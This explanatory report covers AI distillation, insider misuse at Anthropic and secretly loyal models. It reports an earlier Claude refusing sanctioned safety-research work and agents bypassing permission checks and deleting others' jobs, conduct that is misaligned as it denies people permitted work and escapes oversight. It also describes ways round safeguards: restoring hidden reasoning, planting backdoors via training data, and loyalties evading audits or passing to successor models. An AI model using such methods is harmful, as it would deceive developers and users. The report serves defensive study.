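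Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that opened thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. SenseTime, which is not in the table, also bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

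The US agencies call distillation a legitimate and useful technique, but they object to covert copying on an industrial scale that breaches the American companies' terms of use. Breaking those terms does not make distillation itself illegal, though using stolen cards and API keys can be illegal.

It is also unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Moonshot AI still had to build and train a model as large as Kimi K3, and answers from Claude could not replace that work. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy would be hard to test without the companies' training records. A commentator quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says such beliefs are shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

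### Why skills can transfer without the safeguards

A student model learns from the teacher's answers that its developer chooses to keep. If the developer discards every refusal, the training data contains many examples of useful work but none of the teacher declining to help. The teacher's classifiers run outside its weights, so they can't transfer to the student. The developer can add its own safeguards, but they give little protection once it publishes the student's weights.

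Filters on the teacher model keep blocked answers, such as those about dangerous viruses, out of the student's training data. But Anthropic found that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. The company attributes this to the student learning general reasoning skills, which improve its work on almost everything. Anthropic wants tighter controls on distillation, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment.

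Z.ai's preparations for GLM-5.3 show that a teacher model's safeguards can hinder distillation, but also that a distiller can avoid them by using other models. Z.ai's staff turned public records of software flaws into hacking challenges and tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable 5. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Z.ai eventually gave up. It then took solutions from another American company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic observed that the staff chose these two models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. GLM-5.3's sudden improvement at hacking may therefore have come partly from another model's solutions as well as from practice.

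One company's strong filters give limited protection if a competitor offers similar abilities with weaker filters. Developers often treat criminal use and distillation by rivals as separate kinds of misuse, but a public service that stops individual criminals may still help a rival build a downloadable model that those criminals can use without supervision.

### Why a distilled copy is usually weaker

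A copy made from stolen weights gives the same answers as the original in every situation, including ones that nobody has thought to test. A student model is trained on only a sample of the teacher's answers. Its developer can ask the teacher about common programming tasks millions of times and still miss a rare fault that the teacher would have handled well. The student also starts from its own base model, which may be smaller or contain less knowledge. It can reproduce the style of an expert in a field without gaining all of the expert's knowledge.

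Distillers are also limited to models they can query. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the public, but a thief inside the company's systems might be able to take either. The thief could then run the stolen model and read all of the reasoning that is hidden from distillers.

In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said only that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A model can match another on popular tests and still do worse on unfamiliar work. Its developer may have chosen questions for the teacher model with those tests in mind.

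However, a student model might overtake any one of its teachers in a particular field if its developer has enough computing power and skilled staff. The developer can combine answers from several teachers and then train the student on tasks that a program can score. Criminals also don't need an exact copy, and a weaker model that anyone can download may cause more ordinary misuse than a perfect copy that a foreign intelligence service keeps to itself.

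### Making answers less useful for copying

Developers first try to keep distillers out. Anthropic looks for accounts connected to resellers and tries to trace them to one organisation, so it can ban a whole network at once. It can demand proof of identity when an account seems to be in a country Anthropic doesn't serve. It also runs classifiers trained to recognise attempts to extract Claude's abilities. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. They also recommend comparing records across AI companies and cloud providers, because distillers spread their requests among them.

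These measures don't help once a reseller has sold the transcripts of a seemingly ordinary customer. Developers therefore also try to make the answers less useful for training. Claude shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, Anthropic extended this to the short passages that a model writes between actions, such as a comment on a test result before it edits a file. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, condenses passages of 50 to 500 tokens.

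Anthropic tested these defences by fine-tuning models on real transcripts, as a distiller would. It counts an attack as successful if the distiller collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and the student model clearly improves at high-risk work such as coding, hacking or biology. The summaries clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. Volume is also a concern, because even one-thousandth of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would far exceed 10,000, though exchanges and transcripts are not quite the same unit.

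Some distillers had found ways to make Claude restore its hidden reasoning, often by changing earlier parts of a conversation. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API customers from editing the instructions, tools or messages that come before the reasoning. This may inconvenience legitimate programmers whose software rewrites long conversations to save money. Showing customers only a summary of the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to spot where the model went wrong.

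The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that a model trained on them learns less. A distiller could waste a good deal of money before noticing, but the agencies report that Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect in order to detect such measures. Altered answers could also harm a hospital or software company that a classifier wrongly flagged, because it would receive worse answers without knowing it, whereas after an open refusal it would at least know to look for help elsewhere.

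All of these methods are limited because a correct, well-explained answer is useful to a student model for much the same reasons that it is useful to a paying customer. Developers can remove extra material such as the full reasoning, but they cannot make the answers worthless for training without making them worse for customers.

In its August report, Anthropic warns that stricter identity checks and better defences against distillation make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. A state-backed developer that can no longer copy a model through the public service may ask its government's hackers for help, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

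## Misuse by employees, contractors and executives

An employee of an AI company can misuse a model without stealing it, because the company has already given them an account. That model may be stronger and less restricted than any on sale. Asking it for help with a crime leaves only a conversation as evidence, whereas copying the weights or secretly changing a model's training requires interfering with systems that the company guards.

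### What insiders have that customers lack

Staff at AI companies usually get new models before the public does, and some models are never released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, notes that employees used Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, as with the company's other frontier models. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Employees use both models heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and the company has no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

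One internal test asks models to diagnose problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Model 2 has not been through the company's full set of pre-release tests. Anthropic held a shorter review before wide internal use, and began with the parts of the company that had better controls.

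Some insiders can also use helpful-only models, and companies have good reasons to keep these. OpenAI needed one to find out what o3 could do in biology, because refusals would have hidden the answer. Refusals can also hinder safety research. As a controlled experiment, Anthropic once asked Claude to devise new kinds of training data that make a model misbehave. Claude improved existing methods but would not invent new ones, and the researchers noticed only three days later. Anthropic's February report separately assesses a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses less. OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for an evaluation (METR, 2026).

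An employee with a helpful-only model has a stronger model than a criminal with an open-weight one, and has no refusals to remove. Employees may also find it easier than outsiders to persuade an ordinary model to help, because they can make a claim of authorisation sound credible. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts authorisation claims it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

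Exemptions from the safeguard classifiers are at least as important. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. But the people who build and test the classifiers need to see what the model does without them.

Employees can draw on the company's own hardware, whereas customers pay for each request and eventually reach a usage limit. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agents skipped the usual permission checks, and nobody was monitoring them. Staff noticed when the agent, apparently by accident, deleted other people's computing jobs. The employee meant no harm but had put a large amount of computing power to use without involving anyone else.

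Some insiders can also change the safeguards. An engineer may be able to switch off a filter for a group of users, and an executive can decide who is exempt from it.

### Who can check whom

| Group | Typical access | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Models they rate or test, often through an outside vendor | The vendor and the AI company |
| Ordinary staff | Unreleased models for coding and research | Managers and security staff |
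| Privileged engineers | The systems that run models, apply filters and keep logs | Colleagues with similar skills, if a change needs their approval |
| Top executives | Whatever they can order staff to provide | The board, outside trustees and staff willing to refuse |

Individual contractors have the least power, but there are far more of them. Suppose one person in 100,000 would seek help with a biological weapon if given the chance. The probability that a group of *n* people includes at least one such person is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*n*, which is about 0.05% for 50 engineers and about 39% for 50,000 contractors. The rate is invented, but the calculation shows why a company cannot relax its checks on contractors just because each has a narrow job.

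Misuse by executives is difficult to investigate independently. A security team risks little by investigating a contractor, but it may report to the executive it would have to investigate. That executive may also control its budget and decide who stays on the team.

### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic has people talk with its models and rate the answers on what it calls human feedback platforms. Between May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with biological classifiers, and April 2026, about 50,000 people used these platforms without those classifiers. They generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of the August risk report.

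A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging of suspicious requests, so the company could later find them only by going back to the raw transcripts. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' checks were too weak to stop even someone who needed help making a known type of weapon. Anthropic concedes that such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026. Customers who want an exemption from the same classifiers face a stricter process, in which Anthropic manually reviews whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they comply with its policies and how well they protect their systems.

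After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in those eleven months for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly selected red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either harmful or legitimate work.

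This is reasonable evidence against widespread abuse, but weaker evidence that nobody misused the models. An automated reviewer misses some harmful conversations, and the number it flags doesn't show how many. The sample of 30 is also small. If staff drew it from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, as many as 34 of those could have been clearly concerning and the sample would still have had about a one in twenty chance of including none of them. Red-teamers are paid to ask for dangerous material, so even a careful reader may struggle to judge a person's purpose from the text. The Next Web mentions no similar reading of the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams. Leaving them out makes sense if the question is whether contractors abused the gap, but it means the review provides little evidence about employees.

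Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Writing about biological misuse in general, thezvi finds short conversations less reassuring, because a group may be stuck on a single problem that one answer could solve. That is not evidence that a contractor got such an answer, and Anthropic has reported no harm from the gap.

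The gap is stronger evidence about how Anthropic had thought about access. In May 2025, the month the gap opened, the company explained why its protections for model weights did not need to cover sophisticated insiders. The biological threats it had in mind involved many people using unguarded models, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to that. Tens of thousands of people then got unfiltered access through the gap, without a jailbreak or theft.

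In its February 2026 report, Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low. It also now thinks it more likely that other gaps like this one exist.

### The key that reached Mythos Preview

In the second incident, contractors broke the rules on purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic received an outside tip and confirmed that a small number of vendors' staff, hired to label data, had exploited a flaw to get an API key. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work. This access was available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview with no blocking biological classifiers in place.

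Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders and software providers because of its hacking ability. The contractors' route bypassed that selection. Once Anthropic learned of the access, it contained the problem within 90 minutes, which it could not have done if the weights had been stolen.

Press reports from the same month probably describe the same incident, although The Next Web does not connect them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum had used the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an outside contractor. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity.

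The contractors took no weights, reached no customer data and did not break into Anthropic's core networks. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. thezvi agrees that biological misuse is unlikely and would worry more about distillation, though there is no public evidence that distillation happened.

Anthropic could review the contractors' use once it knew where to look, but it learned of the problem from a tip. Without the tip, the access might have lasted longer.

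### What Anthropic's policy asks for, and what it promises

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, sets an unusually demanding standard for insider misuse. Developers should be able to argue strongly that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument must cover unauthorised changes to models and internal tools that are less restricted than public products. Anthropic expects that meeting the standard will require an internal usage policy that even the chief executive and the engineers with the most access cannot bypass.

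This standard is a recommendation for the whole industry. Other parts of the policy bind Anthropic more firmly.

| Part of the policy | What it means for insiders | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide recommendation | Controls should cover everyone, including the chief executive | Anthropic does not commit to meeting it alone |
| Company plan | Keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by people and models | A public goal |
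| Commitment that depends on competitors | If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay work if necessary | Applies only in that situation |
| Governance commitments | Channels for reporting breaches, protection from retaliation and a roughly yearly outside check on procedures | In force now, though Anthropic can amend its policy |

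The recommendation on insiders takes effect when AI can replace all of a company's researchers at a competitive cost, or when automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic does not think it has reached either point. In August it reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85% on the internal test where Model 2 scored 62.8%.

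The recommendations for biological weapons apply at lower levels of ability, but they concentrate on customers and on people who steal models or gain unauthorised access to them. They do not explicitly require a developer to show that a malicious employee with legitimate access would gain little from the model. Similarly, Anthropic must cover a new internal model in a risk report if it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, but a greater risk that an employee could use it to make a weapon does not separately trigger a report.

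A company that filters customers' requests for biological help should have a comparable safeguard for employees and contractors using the same model, whether or not AI can yet automate research. There is a case for waiting to impose strict controls, because they slow research and an insider can do much more damage once a model can do the work of an entire laboratory. But the contractor gap concerned a danger that Anthropic already took seriously enough to put filters on its public products.

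### Usage rules and least access

An internal usage policy can limit each person's use of a model to their assigned work. Banning harmful requests is not enough, because some employees make such requests as part of their jobs. Under a rule based on assigned work, a biologist testing a classifier may ask about dangerous viruses, but a colleague working on billing may not. Reviewers can also check whether someone's use matches their assignments. Anthropic could recognise the contractors' use of Mythos Preview as misuse without proving a harmful purpose, because their assignments did not include using the model.

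A rule deters only people who think someone might enforce it. The principle of least access goes further by giving people only the models and tools their work requires. Anthropic's 2024 plans described several clearance levels, permissions for each role and separate compartments for different kinds of sensitive material.

Contractors who only rate finished answers on the feedback platforms do not need to prompt the model freely. Giving them access only to those answers would remove most opportunities for misuse with little downside. This limit is harder to apply to people whose job is to write realistic conversations or look for new faults. For them, the company could keep the filters on by default and lift only those relevant to an assignment.

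Compartments also reduce the number of employees who can spot a problem. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. The company attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. The change may well prevent leaks, but fewer people can now compare the full report with what they see at work.

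### Logs, approval and vetting

On the feedback platforms, one setting disabled both the filters and the logging of suspicious requests. A company can control the two separately, so that when it lifts a filter for a legitimate reason, logging stays on or even increases. It would then have the most complete records of what the people with the most dangerous access do.

Much of Anthropic's current monitoring is meant to detect models that deceive their users, sabotage a task or weaken the company's security, rather than people who misuse them. Anthropic also plans to log all critical development work, partly to detect concerning behaviour by people. These logs would be more useful against a dishonest employee, but they would also show management in detail what staff do, including staff who are preparing a complaint about management. Access to the logs therefore needs to be limited and recorded.

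Two-person approval can protect safeguards as well as weights. Anthropic's 2024 plans included mandatory code review for production systems and a security team check of every infrastructure change. A second reviewer might have blocked the setting that turned off the classifiers, but only if they knew that the "internal" users included some 50,000 outside contractors. An approval request should therefore state how many people a change affects and who they are.

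Claude Opus 4.8 now reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and thezvi infers that people no longer do most of the reviewing. A model can check every change and cannot be pressured by threats to its career. But whoever controls its instructions may be able to influence its reviews, so a person should still approve changes to important safeguards. If an executive requests the change, the approver should be someone that executive cannot fire.

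Vetting happens before any of these controls apply. It can turn up a false identity or a record of violence, but it cannot reveal what a person with a clean record will want in two years. Vetting 50,000 people thoroughly would also be slow and intrusive. A company could reserve thorough checks for those who need unfiltered access to its strongest models, as long as its systems keep everyone else out.

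### Whistleblowing

Staff may know things that logs don't record, such as an order given in a meeting or a manager's pressure to skip a review. They may also be the only people able to notice misuse by an executive.

Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its scaling policy by name or anonymously. They can choose between at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and an executive who does not report to that officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, and hears promptly about any substantiated case that involves a material safety risk. In early 2026 Anthropic also added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

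The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. This promise matters most when internal channels have failed, because employees can still take their concerns to the public.

These provisions have gaps. The policy requires at least one recipient to be a board member if a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive. The channel covers breaches of this policy, so an employee who sees a colleague using a model for fraud may need a different channel. Contractors employed by a vendor may not know any channel exists, or may fear losing their contract if they report something. The tip about Mythos Preview shows how valuable information from outside the company can be, so reporting channels should be open to vendors' staff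 and to the public.

### Outside assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works for another organisation but has continuing access to a developer's staff or systems. Ordinary outside testing covers less. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that check claims about their abilities and safeguards. These tests do not reveal which employees can use a model without filters. An embedded assessor could ask for the list of exempt employees and check it against the logs.

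Outside assessors need the right to publish their findings as much as they need access. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the findings METR published. An assessor under such terms might be unable to warn the public about misuse by the company's leaders.

METR's work for Anthropic suggests that access to a company's internal information can produce real criticism. A METR staff member tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses that were new to the company, though none as serious as those it already knew about. In May 2026, METR published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which takes planned corrections into account, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic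 had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing. METR (2026) published its original review alongside the updated one, so readers could see its assessment from before Anthropic made any changes. The insider standard in Anthropic's policy depends on how far AI has automated research, so an outside check on that judgement also affects when the standard would apply.

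Assessors whom a company invites are a weak check on its chief executive because the company can decline to renew a voluntary arrangement. A regulator with legal powers, by contrast, can send inspectors without the company's consent. A small team of assessors can also read only a tiny part of what a large company's staff do with its models. Embedded assessors would be more useful against misuse by leaders if employees could report to them in confidence and if ending their access required the board's consent and a public explanation.

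Anthropic's policy already provides for a separate outside review of the company's risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, can demand a review but had not done so by August. A review is mandatory only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and omits information that matters for judging the risk.

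### What other developers have disclosed

Anthropic says it published the failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. The Next Web reports that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI has described using helpful-only models for testing and has answered a METR questionnaire about its risks, but neither account covers how many employees and contractors can use its models without filters, or what went wrong when they did.

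A company that never reviews its old transcripts will find no misuse in them, and one that finds some may not disclose it, so Anthropic does not necessarily have the worst problem. If customers and regulators penalise only the developer that discloses a gap, others will have less reason to look for theirs.

Anthropic's own record is also incomplete. Before publishing its August report, it had a copy of Mythos 5 compare the report with internal messages and documents. The resulting review described the report as largely candid but criticised Anthropic for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. According to the review, Anthropic could have included a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but left the incident out.

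## Models secretly trained to serve one person or group

An employee who misuses a model usually has to keep asking it for help, and every request may leave a record. Someone who tampers with the model's training might have to act only once, and every copy could then work for them, including those that customers and the company itself rely on.

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately trained it to advance a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of the people who operate, audit or use it. That actor, called the principal, might be a government, a company or a single executive. Kwon and colleagues (2026) set out this definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* and urge AI researchers to make the threat a priority.

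### What sets a secret loyalty apart

A shop's chatbot that recommends the shop's own products is loyal to the shop, but customers can see this and allow for it. Kwon and colleagues think regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a developer states openly, for instance in its published rules for a model. These can't work on a loyalty nobody knows about.

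A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model take a particular action when a particular trigger appears. In a simple backdoor, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the action in advance. With a secret loyalty, the attacker can instead give the model a general goal and leave it to work out how to pursue it, as Joe Kwon explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*. This demands much more of the model, which has to know whom it serves and what they want, recognise an opportunity to help, and judge whether anyone would notice. A simple backdoor that serves a particular actor also counts as a secret loyalty under Kwon and colleagues' definition.

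Models can also pick up hidden aims that nobody intended. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on models that hide their aims, distinguishes how a hidden aim arose from what the aim is. An employee might plant a loyalty to themselves, or an extremist might plant an ideology. Badly designed training could accidentally produce a loyalty to the chief executive or a drive for self-preservation.

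In one well-known case of apparent loyalty in a public model, people found in July 2025 that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues' summary of their paper, xAI described this as unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty in the sense used here, although it could have looked the same to a user. A company needs to correct the model in either case, but after deliberate tampering it also needs to find the person responsible, who may have altered other models. If accidental loyalties turn out to be common, that person could pass off a planted one as another accident of training.

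### How broad the loyalty is

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth describes when the loyalty takes effect, from only when a single password is given to whenever the model, constantly watching, finds an opportunity. Action-space breadth describes what the model may then do, from one action fixed in advance to anything it judges useful. The table uses the example of a hypothetical recipe assistant that is secretly loyal to a jam company called Brambleworth.

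| When the loyalty takes effect | One fixed action | Actions the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Only after a trigger | When a user types "picnic at noon", the assistant adds Brambleworth's slogan to the recipe. | When a user types "picnic at noon", the assistant looks for any way to help Brambleworth in the rest of the conversation. |
| Whenever the model sees an opportunity | The assistant judges when a mention would help, but all it ever does is recommend Brambleworth's jam. | The assistant may suggest a jam tart, describe a rival's jam coolly or, if the user seems to be testing it, do nothing. |

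A secret loyalty is hard to find when it has a narrow trigger. If the trigger is a password of eight random lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, so auditors are very unlikely to type the right one by chance. They have many more chances to notice a loyalty that can affect any conversation. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider a general political bias the least worrying kind of hidden influence because testers can reveal it by asking many questions about politics.

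A secretly loyal model is more useful to its principal if it can choose how to act, but only if it is capable enough to choose well. The hardest case for auditors is a model that gains this freedom through a password, because it behaves normally until it receives the password and can then adapt to the situation. The attacker still has to get the password to the model at the right moment, which may require continued access to the company's systems or a customer's.

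### Who could tamper with training

An outsider can publish harmful text in the hope that a developer will collect it for pretraining. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Banerjee and Aarne report that this created a backdoor that let users bypass the model's safeguards. The case showed that one person without inside access could affect a widely used model, although the backdoor didn't make the model loyal to anyone. Outsiders have little control over the result, because they don't know which documents the developer will keep or what the model will learn from them.

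Insiders have better opportunities than outsiders because most of the data for the later stages of training is private, and an engineer who works with it may also know how the company's filters operate. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully than text from the internet, because they expect attacks to come from outside. Junior engineers may have direct access to the data and the weights while attracting less attention than an executive would.

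Executives can often override a company's controls and may also be able to present unusual access as a business need. A leader without the skill to train a model secretly would normally need an engineer's help, and the engineer could refuse or report the request. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) raises the possibility that an insider could instead use a model without refusals. Some employees can already use these helpful-only models, which could do the work once they are good enough at AI research.

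Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. A state can recruit an employee or steal an employee's credentials, and it can work on a target for years, though it risks retaliation if anyone traces the operation to it. They think ordinary criminals have little reason to try, because stealing data or demanding ransoms pays better for less effort.

### How a loyalty could pass to later models

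AI companies replace their models often, so a loyalty planted today may disappear before the model has much power. It would last longer if the model could influence the training of its successors. A model that does a company's research might choose training data, write new examples, change the training code and judge the results. At any of these steps, a loyal model could try to give the next model the same loyalty, so that the principal would not have to tamper again. Forethought fears that such a series of models could eventually help its principal seize power.

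Some of this access already exists at Anthropic, where models write code, generate data and review proposed changes. People still direct the research, and a secret loyalty might not carry over when a new model is trained. Kwon and colleagues cite experiments in which hidden behaviour persisted through safety training, but keeping a behaviour within one model is easier than passing a general goal to the next.

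Joe Kwon thinks defenders have an advantage when a loyal model tries to pass its loyalty on to a later model. Although the loyal model might help its principal in many small ways, it can only pass on its loyalty by affecting the later model's data, weights, code or instructions, which a company can guard closely. However, the company may use AI models to guard them, and Kwon and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of tampered data planted a backdoor in a safeguard classifier without weakening it enough for testers to notice.

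### Records of training data

A company that knows where its training data came from can look for tampering before training and investigate later if something seems wrong. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the source and date of each document, every change that filters make to the data, and which model wrote any artificial examples. Material from outside suppliers would need extra checks.

Filtering training data is unlikely to be enough on its own. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 harmful documents planted a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. To get 250 documents past a filter that catches 99% of them, an attacker would have to plant 25,000. A filter that catches 99.9% would raise that to 250,000, which is still only about 0.0003% of the training text for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens.

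Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let through enough harmful text. But planting 250,000 documents is a thousand times as much work as planting 250, and more likely to attract attention. The risk is greater when the attacker is an insider, because the calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every harmful document, but someone who knows how the filter works could write documents it would miss. On the other hand, Joe Kwon expects a general loyalty to require considerably more data than a simple backdoor, which would give the filter more to find.

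Harmful data may also look harmless. Joe Kwon describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a model that favoured the United Kingdom wrote answers to ordinary questions. The researchers removed every overt reference to the country, but a model from a different developer still came to favour it after training on the remaining data. Even a filter designed with full knowledge of the attack failed to prevent this. It is an open question whether the method could also make a model secretly plan on the UK's behalf, which goes much further than naming it as a favourite country.

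Training data records remain useful when filters fail, because investigators can return to the data with a specific suspicion. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes an experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which auditors identified a model's planted goal after finding the training data that had produced it. The records need to cover every stage of training, since an attacker might divide the tampering between stages so that each part looks innocent.

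Banerjee and Aarne would ideally like companies to save the state of a model at every training step, but expect this to need more storage than the companies have. If a model the size of Kimi K3 took 100,000 steps to train, saving its weights after every step would require at least 156,000 terabytes. A company could more easily keep all the training data, the order in which it was used, and occasional copies of the weights.

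### Controls on changes to training

Records are of little use if the person who tampers with the data can also edit the records. A company can store them on systems that allow new entries but no changes to old ones. Banerjee and Aarne also want several people to approve changes to the data, the filters and the model that customers receive. They suggest regularly testing the filters on known harmful samples, so that staff notice if someone has weakened the filters.

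Someone could also replace an approved model with a different one. To detect this, a company can compute a hash, a short code that changes if any of the model's weights change. It records the hash when auditors approve the model and later compares it with the hash of the model in use. Forethought suspected in January 2026 that leading companies did not reliably prevent such swaps. If that is still true, even a perfect audit is weak evidence about the model customers are using.

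Hashes don't help much during training, because the weights change at every step. Auditors also can't rely on repeating the training and comparing the results, since two runs on the same data usually produce slightly different weights. Banerjee and Aarne want more research into exactly repeatable training, which would let outsiders check that the recorded data produced the model.

Anthropic's non-binding security plans, published in 2024, include decoys such as fake model weights to expose intruders. They also include records of where software packages come from, but list no comparable records for training data. Kwon and colleagues recommend that controls on training also apply to executives. This would be a significant change at any company where a senior person can order an exception.

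### Audits with and without access to the weights

The simplest way to audit a model is to question it and study its answers, a method called black-box testing. Lamerton and Roger report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that small demonstration models with narrow loyalties have escaped detection in such audits. Auditors may never produce the input that triggers the loyal behaviour, and a capable model may recognise a test.

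Auditors have one advantage over people looking for hidden aims in general, because only a limited number of actors could plausibly be the principal. They could list 25 leaders, companies and governments and write 40 realistic situations for each, in which the model could favour that actor. With a matching version of each situation about someone else, this would take 2,000 tests, which is quite feasible. Auditors could also impersonate a suspected principal, since a model that takes instructions from one person needs some way to recognise them. This would not work if the model relied on a secret password, unless the auditors found it.

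Interpreting the answers is harder than collecting them. In one of Lamerton and Roger's checks, 70% of the smallest model's answers to extreme prompts looked loyal, even though nobody had trained it to be loyal. An auditor without an unaltered model for comparison could easily have taken this as evidence of tampering.

White-box audits also examine a model's weights and internal calculations. Banerjee and Aarne report that these audits can often detect backdoors that questioning misses. To find a secret loyalty, Kwon and colleagues suggest looking for signs that one person or organisation has a special influence on the model's choices. This is difficult because a model will have learned a great deal about any famous leader for ordinary reasons. A narrow loyalty may also leave fewer traces than a broad one. A broadly loyal model has to keep considering whether to act, even in conversations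 where it does nothing, and Joe Kwon hopes researchers can learn to detect that reasoning.

### Separate teams and independent checks

Someone who plants a secret loyalty in a model and knows exactly how auditors will test it can keep adjusting the model until it passes. Forethought therefore suggests that companies may need to keep some details of their audits from the people who train models. Banerjee and Aarne would similarly divide the work on data filters between teams, so that no single employee understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this slows the work and gives more power to the few people who do understand the system.

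Separation inside a company doesn't protect against a chief executive who manages both teams. Outside assessors could help if they used some tests that the company had never seen. They would need the weights and the data records as well as ordinary access to the model, because audits with only ordinary access have already missed narrow loyalties.

Customers can also compare models from different developers. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government buy from several companies and have the models check each other's work, because an attacker who has compromised one company probably hasn't compromised the rest. The models are less independent if one was trained on another's answers, as in distillation. Phantom Transfer suggests that some hidden preferences could spread this way, but it doesn't show that a full loyalty could.

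If these checks leave doubt, a customer can give the model narrow tasks, monitor what it does and keep it away from critical systems. Kwon and colleagues think robust monitoring could limit a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions. That would be reassuring for a coding assistant in a small company, but less so for a model that advises thousands of officials, because slight distortions in its advice could add up.

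### How serious the threat is now

People already rely on AI models for work that an attacker would want to influence. Kwon and colleagues point out that models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and write a significant amount of software. Banerjee and Aarne imagine that in 2028 Chinese intelligence has altered a popular coding agent to put subtle flaws into American software. The developer discovers this nine months later, when nobody can tell which of the new code is safe. This attack would need only a backdoor, not a model that makes its own plans.

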